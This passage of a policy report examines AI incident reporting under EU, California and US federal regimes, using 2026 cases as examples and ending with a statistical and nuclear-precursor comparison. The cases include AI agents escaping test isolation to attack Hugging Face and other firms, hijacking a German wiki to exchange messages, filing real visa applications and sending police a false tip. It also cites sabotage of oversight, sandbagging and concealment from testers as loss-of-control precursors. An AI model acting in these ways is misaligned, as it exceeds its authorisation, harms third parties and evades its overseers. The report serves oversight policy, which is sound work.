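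Near misses appear in the template only as supporting information. The full report on a serious incident should describe any pattern of connected near misses that the developer's monitoring has found, but near misses do not require a report of their own. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the Code also requires developers to consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and that near misses can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model. The AI Office might therefore hear about some near misses indirectly. When OpenAI's agents used the internet without permission in May, the Code required the company to take this into account, but probably did not require it to report the event at the time.

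Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. This protection is much weaker than the immunity American pilots get, because the AI Office can still act on what it learns. Hennis puts the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, which for a large company would far exceed California's $1 million.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

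Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the attack triggered a duty to report, but only on a generous reading of the law. The attack killed nobody, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing public suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which appears to mean harm to physical objects, at least for AI systems. A court that applied Article 3(49) literally would probably find that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

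Bastians and Herbosch rely instead on the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models, which extend the term to serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure". The Code contains a similar provision. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, and EU courts interpret a law in light of its purpose as well as its wording. The reporting duty is meant to keep the AI Office informed about systemic risks, and it would do that poorly if it excluded cyberattacks.

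That reading must also cover a model that attacks someone else, although "related to the model" might suggest that the model must be the victim. The guidelines give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, in which a model could copy its own weights out of a secure environment, so the Commission evidently also considered models as attackers. The Code also lists cyber offences by models among the risks developers must address. Bastians and Herbosch consider this attack serious because about 1,200 agents got around the measures isolating them, and some 700 of them then took part.

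The last obstacle is that the Act generally covers only models that a company has placed on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on July 9, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, also points out that Sol is a product available in Europe. Since the definition includes indirect causes, Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement was enough to trigger the reporting duty, and that a useful report would then also have to describe the internal model.

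In August, Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep reached the opposite conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that the event probably falls outside the reporting duty. Küsters relies on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, and notes that the attacking model was unreleased and OpenAI was testing it internally. The exemption fits the internal model well, but Küsters does not consider Sol.

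The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, explains. OpenAI had planned a closed test, but its agents escaped into the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves its controlled environment. That is a good argument about what the law should do, but the exception for real-world testing seems to have been written for tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory.

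The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. If internal use counts, the developer cannot use the exemption, which covers only what happens before a model is placed on the market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach does not provide enough legal certainty.

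More evidence about the attack would settle only part of this dispute:

| Question | Fact or wording? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Sol contribute to the break-in, and was it on the EU market by then? | Mostly fact | OpenAI's logs and release records |
| Does internal use place a model on the market? | Wording | A Commission interpretation or a court ruling |
| Does the exemption cover a test that escapes? | Wording | A Commission interpretation or a court ruling |
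| Can a cyberattack by a model be a serious incident without physical damage? | Wording | Clearer guidelines, or an amended definition |
| Was this attack serious enough? | Both | A threshold, then evidence about the attack |

Bastians and Herbosch have the better argument about the Hugging Face attack, mainly because a released model took part. If the next attack involves only an internal model, Küsters's reading would be much harder to rebut. Bastians and Herbosch want the duty to cover internal models whose actions have a foreseeable and substantial effect in the EU, but they are unsure whether the current Act allows it. They also want the AI Office to clarify that developers must report near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk, along with incidents involving weapons, loss of control or harmful manipulation.

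OpenAI's decision to report does not settle the question either. Listed American companies sometimes disclose cyberattacks before deciding whether they have to, and OpenAI may have been similarly cautious.

### The incidents OpenAI did not report

OpenAI filed no report on a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Bastians and Herbosch describe OpenAI agents flooding the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to Euractiv, independent security researchers revealed the incident in September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

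Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. The company also may not have understood what its agents had done until outsiders told it. The first problem calls for a clearer definition and the second for better monitoring, but the missing report alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Accounts conflict about whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which cites Reuters, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had. Eleven days after Regnier's statement, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The confusion may come from Regnier's wording. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he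 said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, which could have meant the earlier one about Hugging Face.

Hennis assumes that OpenAI reported the wiki but doubts that it had to, since the takeover caused no obvious harm of the kinds listed in Article 3(49). A regulator would still want to know about a precursor like a wiki full of messages between agents.

### What the AI Office did next

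The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). By early September it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but did not name the companies.

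So the reports led an authority to ask further questions, which is more than California's law achieved in the same case. It is harder to tell how much the AI Office learned from OpenAI's report itself, because both companies also disclosed the attack publicly.

The public has learned little from the reporting system. In September the Commission would not say when it had received the report that Regnier mentioned, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI met the deadline. Neither Article 73 nor the reporting clause of Article 55 requires authorities to publish reports or warn other developers. National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but the Commission's draft guidance mentions an alert system for other authorities only in one unfinished line. Bastians and Herbosch note that Article 78(5) allows EU regulators to share some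 confidential information with their American counterparts. American officials could therefore learn from EU regulators about an incident that an American company had no duty to report under American law.

For high-risk systems, Article 73 requires a national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. The controllers near Reagan National Airport never had the benefit of such a deadline, and Article 55 sets none for the AI Office.

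Neither duty automatically triggers an independent investigation. Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own system, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must cooperate with the authorities and tell them before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. For general-purpose models, the developer writes the root cause analysis. The AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself, but it is not required to do either after a serious incident. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as in ordinary service. AI developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release, when the EU's reporting duty is least certain to apply.

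## What is learned without a legal duty

Neither California nor the EU clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, yet the public knows a good deal about it. A reporting duty is useful only for what it adds to what journalists, researchers and developers would have published anyway. They published enough in 2026 for a rough estimate of what a duty would have added.

### Counting incidents from the news

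The two best-known collections of AI incidents both start from news stories but select them differently. At the AI Incident Database, readers submit links to news stories, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or adds to an existing entry. By 2026 the numbers assigned to its incidents had reached at least 1,633, compared with the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues examined for their 2025 paper. The total may be lower than the highest number, because editors may have merged or withdrawn some entries.

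The OECD's monitor relies mostly on software, which gathers news articles, groups those about the same event, and gives each article a label with a short explanation. The monitor records both incidents, which must involve actual harm, and hazards, which the OECD defines as events that could plausibly lead to harm. This definition is broader than a near miss, and it differs from safety researchers' usual use of "hazard" to mean a dangerous condition. In June 2026, for example, the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models because it feared that people could use them for hacking. The monitor's entry, *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), explains that this was not an incident, because nobody had been harmed, but that a direct government order was more than background news. If such orders count as hazards, the number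 of recorded hazards will rise whenever governments intervene more, even if no model has misbehaved.

Entries also vary enormously in size, though each counts as one incident. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promoted eating disorders and self-harm. Another covers the exposure of more than 100,000 chatbot conversations that search engines had indexed. A third covers unsanctioned actions by agents from Anthropic and OpenAI during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

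The titles of all three entries contain "allegedly", "reported" or "reportedly", because the editors usually can't check what happened. They often can't learn why it happened either, which is the weakness Richards and colleagues identified.

A rising incident count could mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that people are using it more, or that reporters have become more interested. The events of 2026 illustrate the last possibility. Between July and October, the public learned of incidents that had happened in January, May, July and August. A chart by publication date would show a sudden rise in the summer, although the incidents happened over most of the year. A chart by either date would leave out how much agents were being used, so readers could not tell from it which of the phases defined by Abraham and colleagues these incidents belong to.

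### One fault at four developers

Some of the 2026 incidents had a common source. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers, told four developers in late July that their models had broken into real systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards the breaches by Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google models as a single issue. The companies disclosed them separately.

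On July 30, Anthropic announced three break-ins it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. On September 9, its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. The first search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR, the nonprofit that had also examined the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious.

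Meta disclosed its case on August 5. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted it as the third of its kind in recent weeks. Meta's statement, quoted in Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), described the event as similar to those other companies had already reported. Admitting the breach was probably easier after two competitors had admitted theirs. Google was the last of the four to disclose. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies, and Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment.

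These events are a good test of any incident database because they can be counted in several ways. A database could record one underlying issue, four affected developers, or each break-in separately. Anthropic's four break-ins, Google's three and Meta's one make eight, before counting OpenAI's. A regulator could defend any of these totals, but a trend would be meaningless if the counting rule changed from year to year.

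There is also a dispute about what kind of failure this was. Anthropic says its models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented the failures. That is a fair account of how the models got out, but it doesn't explain why they attacked what they found. Engineers would fix the network in either case, but they would also look at the model's training if they classified the events as failures of the model.

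Anthropic's January break-in looks like a precursor of the others, since it happened in a test by the same company and followed the same sort of error. If someone had noticed it at the time, Irregular might have fixed the problem before the later breaches. Nobody did, so even a strict reporting law would not have produced a warning.

Agreements within the industry can help spread a warning once somebody has one. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including all four developers, agreed in 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In this case Irregular could warn all four itself because they were its customers. Developers with no common supplier would depend more on such an agreement, but it doesn't help smaller companies outside the group or oblige anyone to inform the public.

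### The visa applications

A month after the September post, Anthropic disclosed a different set of events. In the best-documented case, a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, Hoefer explains, the model submitted the real form on a State Department website, filing 20 incomplete visa applications.

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, give most of the dates:

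| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model submits the first application | May |
| Model submits 19 more | August |
| Anthropic discovers the applications | Late September |
| Anthropic tells the State Department | October 8 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | October 9 |

Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the applications. The first one went unnoticed for about four months, while the company published between one and three weeks after discovery. If someone had noticed the first application in May, Anthropic could probably have prevented the other 19.

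The State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It groups them into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned that the State Department was one of them because an official there told Axios.

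Officials took the events more seriously. The White House task force called the use of government systems "unauthorized and fraudulent". In July, another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. A false tip is minor compared with a cyberattack, but it could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. When disclosure is voluntary, the developer decides how serious an event must be before telling anyone else.

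### The German website

Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) revealed on September 4 that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages. It cited new research published that day and two people familiar with the matter. The episode began in May, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*. The claim in that headline that OpenAI revealed the episode doesn't fit Reuters' account of its sources.

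The Danish newspaper B.T. summarised Reuters' findings in *Sværm af AI-agenter kaprede tysk hjemmeside i hidtil ukendt hændelse* (2026). It reported that people at OpenAI had learned several weeks earlier that AI agents had taken over a German website, and kept it secret while the company's leaders dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. The delay is understandable, but it suggests that voluntary disclosure may be slowest when a company has several incidents at once, which is when outsiders most need to know.

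Twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and published its own framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developer intended (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). The framework is better than no policy, but OpenAI wrote the definition, applies it and can change it.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

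The main cases compare as follows:

| Event in 2026 | Delay before the public learned | Who made it public | Legal duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model breaks into an outside system, January | Seven to eight months | Anthropic | None clear in the US, arguable in the EU |
| OpenAI agents take over a German website, from May | Three to four months | Researchers and Reuters | None clear in the US, doubtful in the EU |
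| Anthropic model submits visa applications, May and August | About five months for the first, six to ten weeks for the others | Anthropic and US officials | None clear |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip, July | Two to three months | Anthropic and the police | None clear |
| Meta model breaks into another company, by late July | One or two weeks after Irregular's warning | Meta | None clear in the US, arguable in the EU |
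| Google model breaks into three companies, by late July | About seven weeks after Irregular's warning | Google, after a newspaper asked | None clear in the US, arguable in the EU |

Lawyers have debated the EU question about the break-ins in relation to Hugging Face. In the United States, other laws leave a similar gap. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a company may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour found in testing unless it exposes private data, harms consumers, matters to investors or falls under industry-specific rules. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the attacks in 2026 exposed no personal data, so state data breach laws rarely applied.

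### What the White House has demanded

The visa applications did little damage, but they prompted the strongest federal statement on reporting so far. On October 9, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, and that this "is not optional". Curi and colleagues point out that the statement left enforcement and penalties unclear.

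The task force linked its demand to an agreement that President Trump had signed with leading developers in September. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called the agreement "morally binding". Fischer and Presta say that it commits the signatories to four layers of controls and audits. A moral commitment doesn't create a legal duty, and neither does a press statement. For that, the government would need a new law, or an agency would have to find the authority in an existing one.

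Developers may comply anyway. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers about the safety of their products. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June showed that the administration is willing to use other powers too. A developer could therefore reasonably fear ignoring the demand, but it would not know which events the demand covers, and the task force promised no protection for honest reports.

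The reporting system does not exist yet. Emil Michael, the defence official responsible for it, is supposed to design it to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, and at the end of November there was still no clear federal duty to report.

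The agencies' guidance is more specific. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) appeared on October 16 and sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Three concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Others would make reports more useful, such as deciding in advance how to recognise and score a control incident or near miss, and setting up a way for outsiders to report problems to the company. Hoefer adds that the guidance, unlike California's law, creates channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies.

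CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) confirms that all ten practices are voluntary. The agencies therefore have no power to impose their good definition, and the task force's demand, though it sounds compulsory, lacks one. Combining the two would probably require Congress. Merken and Scarcella mention a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". In mid-November, Thallam still described a reporting regime as something Congress could plausibly create.

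### What a duty would have added

Companies voluntarily disclosed more in 2026 than existing laws would have made them disclose. California's law had produced no public report of a critical safety incident, while Anthropic alone described four break-ins and several lesser events, and gave some explanation of the causes. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts, which no American reporting law would have required. People who doubt the need for a mandate can reasonably cite this record.

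The record is less reassuring because it comes from an unusual year. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Legislators were debating stronger controls throughout the summer, so companies had good reason to look cooperative. That pressure may fade, and a developer with less to gain from a reputation for safety might not respond to it at all.

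A law requiring every developer to notify the government within 15 days of learning of an incident would have helped in some of these cases but not in others. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications within roughly that time anyway. Australia would have heard about the Medicare portal about two weeks sooner. Google would have had to report by mid-August, about five weeks before the public heard, but the public would have heard no sooner if the report had been confidential, like those California collects. The deadline would have made no difference to the January break-in, because Anthropic did not discover it until August.

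A deadline would therefore have worked best against companies that knew about an incident and waited. Finding incidents sooner would take a duty to monitor, such as a requirement to search logs for unauthorised activity at fixed intervals. Anthropic's searches suggest this is feasible, at least for a large developer that can use its own models for most of the reading.

A legal duty to report could also give an agency the power to demand answers. On August 10, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the tests before July 23. Anthropic's reply did not address the question, according to a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. The letter repeats the question and includes others about whether anyone had collected network logs from the tests and whose job it was to review them. Investigators would need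 those facts to judge whether Anthropic had missed a warning. Congress can issue subpoenas, but an agency with the power to inspect records could check them without waiting for Anthropic to reply.

Undisclosed incidents are the hardest part of the baseline to assess. Drug safety researchers can compare reports with patients' notes, but an organisation affected by an AI agent may not know that one was responsible. The State Department had 20 strange visa applications in its system and apparently learned where they came from only when Anthropic called.

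An outside reviewer with access to a developer's logs could check a random sample of transcripts and estimate how many incidents the developer's own search had missed. Anthropic found its January break-in while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had begun to read them.

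## What reports could reveal under each view of AI risk

An agency needs a rough idea of what share of incidents are reported before it can interpret the reports it receives, or a year without any. It also needs to know what to look for, because people who disagree about AI's dangers expect different things to go wrong first.

The "no regret" claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute applies to every future of AI. The following five hypotheses cover most of the futures in dispute, and more than one of them could be true:

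| Hypothesis | Likely warnings | Who would see them first |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring ordinary harms | Many similar failures, such as deleted files and bad advice | Users, and businesses that deploy AI |
| Growing misuse by people | Smaller frauds and hacks, failed attempts at worse | Developers that monitor accounts, victims, police |
| Loss of control after smaller failures | Agents that evade limits or deceive their developers | Developers' own staff |
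| Sudden catastrophe | Few, or ones that a company or an AI system conceals | Perhaps nobody |
| Slow social harms | A gradual change across a large population | Researchers who compare groups, developers with usage data |

### Harms that arrive as events

Reporting suits recurring ordinary harms best. There may be thousands of similar failures a year, so an agency would hear about the common ones even if people reported only about one in twenty, as with the side effects of medicines. Regulators can also act on these harms without a theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the 2010 Flash Crash, a brief collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new circuit breakers on trading.

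The frontier AI laws would miss most of these harms, because they set high thresholds and place the duty to report on developers rather than on the businesses that use AI. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a breach that exposes 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. That breach would fall far below California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

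Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents need international attention and tested them on ten cases. Several cases involved misuse, where the evidence is often split between people who don't communicate. If a chatbot gives someone expert help with a pathogen, the developer has the conversation but may never learn what the user did next, and a hospital treating the patients might not know the conversation took place. If a law requires reports only after harm is confirmed, the developer has to report something it can't observe. Gomez and colleagues would make a few events reportable whether or not harm follows, much as international health rules require countries to report a single case of smallpox.

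Misuse can also consist of acts that each look minor. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues rate a single image as moderately severe and the whole pattern as severe or catastrophic. EU financial rules already make banks combine computer failures that share a cause, and AI laws could include a similar rule.

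Another of the ten cases fits poorly into any AI incident law. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The criteria excluded this case because AI had not caused the shooting. That limit is defensible for an AI incident law, although the police would presumably have wanted to be warned.

If the third hypothesis is right, events like the break-ins of 2026 would precede a loss of control. Developers would have to file nearly all reports of such events, and the agency would then have to decide which reports matter. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) lists sabotage of human control, deliberate underperformance on tests and strategic deception among the possible precursors. But researchers have not established which combination of these behaviours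 means a system is close to escaping control, and which are isolated failures in a particular test. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also cautions that early warning shots may be hard to identify.

Incident reports could fail to show a growing danger if AI models get better at concealing it. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, gives them an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. Suppose ten warning events happen in a year and developers report half of them, so the agency receives about five reports. If the number of events rose to 40 while better concealment cut the reporting rate to one in eight, the agency would still receive about five reports and could not tell from the total that events had quadrupled.

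Under the fourth hypothesis, there is little to report until the catastrophe. The first serious failure might happen at full scale, as with a dam that holds for decades and then bursts, or a model might behave well until it was capable enough for misbehavior to succeed. A reporting duty would then fail as a source of warning, though it could still speed up the emergency response and help investigators afterwards.

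### Harms with no event to report

Slow social harms escape incident reporting because there may be no distinct incident to report. Gomez and colleagues call them "standing conditions", meaning low-level harms that continue across a large population without a clear beginning or end. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If that share rose to 0.1%, more than 200,000 additional people would be affected each week, but there might still be no specific date or conversation for anyone to report.

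Subtle bias poses a related problem for incident reporting because no single answer would look like an incident. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but that models trained this way still show subtler biases in their word choices and associations.

Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks handle fraud. Banks expect some losses every month and issue an alert when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer could similarly measure the share of users who show signs of emotional dependence and notify an agency if that share rose abnormally. Developers would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI counts users with certain mental health risks, while Anthropic has looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1.5 million conversations, so nobody can combine their figures. Even with common definitions, a rising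 share would not prove that the chatbot caused the problem, since people who are already unwell may use it more.

This is a monitoring duty, closer to the quarterly updates that Babic and colleagues propose for medical devices than to an incident report. If the fifth hypothesis is right, a conventional incident reporting law would reveal very little, even if companies complied faithfully.

### Models with no accountable developer

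All of these reports depend on someone who can observe the event and has a duty to report it. Often no such person exists for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company that trained the model keeps no logs of what others do with it, and the person running it may be anonymous, abroad or a criminal.

In one of Gomez and colleagues' cases, a volunteer software maintainer rejected a coding agent's proposed change, and the agent then researched the maintainer and attacked them publicly. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. The maintainer could report the attack, but no developer could explain it or check whether the agent had targeted anyone else.

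An incident could be more serious than damage to one person's reputation. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm (a program that copies itself between machines) that changes its strategy as it spreads. Laws that define frontier models by the cost or computing power of training would probably not cover the small models suited to such a worm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't realistically stop capable models from spreading. If they are right, this gap in legal coverage will remain unless lawmakers close it.

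Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the whole supply chain. Cloud companies could report agents that attack others from their servers, and businesses could report failures of agents they build on open models. Victims already report some cyberattacks under other laws, but they often can't tell whether AI was involved. Criminals who run AI on their own computers won't report what they do with it.

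If developers report half of the events on models they host, but nine in ten events involve open-weight models and go unreported, the overall reporting rate is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Someone planning a crime also has a reason to choose a model that no company monitors. A stricter law for developers could therefore push misuse onto unmonitored models, and the agency might mistake the resulting fall in reports for an improvement.

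### What a year of silence proves

The reporting rate determines how likely an agency is to get any warning at all. Let λ be the average number of warning events in a year, meaning incidents that could alert an agency to a larger danger, and q the probability that someone reports each one. The agency then expects λq reports a year, and the chance that it receives at least one is:

1 − exp(−λq)

This formula assumes that warning events happen independently at a steady average rate, and that each has the same chance q of reaching the agency, whether or not the others do.

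An official can also ask what to conclude if no reports arrive. Suppose the official begins with even odds between two possibilities: either there are λ warning events a year, or there are none. Silence is certain if there are none, and has probability exp(−λq) otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the warning events are happening unseen is then exp(−λq) / (1 + exp(−λq)). The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured λ or q for AI:

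| Warning events a year (λ) | Reporting rate (q) | Chance of at least one report | Probability that the events are happening, after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 39% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 39% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

If only 5% of events are reported, a year without reports should barely reassure an agency that considered ten events a year and no events equally likely. It lowers the probability of ten events a year from 50% to 38%. If 50% are reported, a year without reports almost rules out ten events a year. The agency would need ten years without reports at the 5% rate to learn as much as from one at the 50% rate.

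Abraham and colleagues write that a lack of recorded incidents should count as "absence of evidence", not "evidence of absence". This is sound advice when a reporting system catches only a small share of incidents, as is probably the case for a new kind of AI incident. It is too pessimistic as a general rule, because a lack of reports from a system that catches half of all events is strong evidence that such events are not common.

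The independence assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and a company's lawyers may decide how to treat all of its incidents. Suppose all ten events happen at one developer that has a 5% chance of reporting everything and otherwise reports nothing. The average reporting rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report falls from 39% to 5%. Even if the developer had a 50% chance of reporting everything, a year without reports would leave a 33% probability that the events were happening, compared with 0.7% if each event were reported independently. Several independent sources, such as staff, customers and outside evaluators, are therefore more useful than one source with the same average rate.

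False alarms make the reports weaker evidence. If the agency receives 20 irrelevant reports a year and can't distinguish them from real warnings, ten warning events, each with a 5% chance of being reported, would raise the expected total from 20 to 20.5. The total would ordinarily vary by four or five from year to year, so nobody would notice the change.

A lack of reports is most misleading about the risk of sudden catastrophe. Suppose an official gives equal odds to three possibilities: AI is safe and produces no warning events, a loss of control is coming that will first produce ten warning events a year, or a sudden catastrophe is coming that will first produce only one every two years. Half of all warning events are reported. After a year without reports, the probability of the second possibility rightly falls from 33% to 0.4%. The probability that AI is safe rises to 56%, but the probability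 of a sudden catastrophe also rises, from 33% to 44%, because a year without reports is likely in both cases and does little to distinguish them.

An official who treated a year with no reported incidents as proof of safety would be falsely reassured. Challenger's nine successful flights gave managers some evidence that the shuttle worked, but a shuttle with a fatal flaw that rarely caused failure would have had much the same record. A reporting law could encourage this mistake by replacing a known lack of data with an official count of zero.

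### How the nuclear regulator scores near misses

So far, every warning event has counted the same. But an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that copies itself to an outside server might each produce a single report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accounts for differences in severity between nuclear events through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how close each event came to damaging a reactor core.

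An expert group recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up the programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The programme relies on reports that nuclear plants must file by law when a safety function fails or degrades, or when a plant departs from the terms of its licence. In *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, Sattison (2004) describes compliance as "virtually absolute", because the penalties are severe and NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant. A first screening removes about 85% of the reports. Analysts then examine the rest using a computer model of the plant where the event happened.

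The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the two measures that analysts calculate. If something disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside electricity, they calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the core would have been damaged given what had already gone wrong. If a safety component was broken but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the component was out of action.

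A simplified example shows the first calculation. A plant loses outside power, and one of its two emergency generators doesn't work. The core is now at risk only if the second generator also fails and the operators can't restore power in time. If those chances are 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, the conditional probability is:

1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500, or 2 × 10⁻³

Both chances are invented, and the NRC's models contain many more branches. But the NRC calculated the same total for a real event in 1996, when the Catawba 2 reactor lost outside power in a storm and one emergency generator could not supply its circuit for nearly two and a half hours.

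An event normally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if its score is at least one in a thousand. The most recent significant precursor was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Several faults had been found there on different dates, including cracked nozzles, damage to the reactor vessel's lid and an emergency sump that might have clogged. The NRC analysed them together and gave them a score of six in a thousand.

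The results show that a raw count is a poor measure of risk. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. In 2024 the plants filed 165 reports, from which the NRC identified nine precursors. It identified a tenth from an inspection finding about a generator failure for which the plant had filed no such report, so even this system benefits from a source besides plant reports.

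### Why AI has no equivalent

The nuclear calculation starts from a well-defined accident. Engineers can list the main ways to damage a core and draw each as a tree of successive failures. They also know how often the parts fail. The NRC's early analysts, for example, divided observed failures by the estimated number of times a system had been called on, in both tests and real events. AI incident reports usually lack such a denominator.

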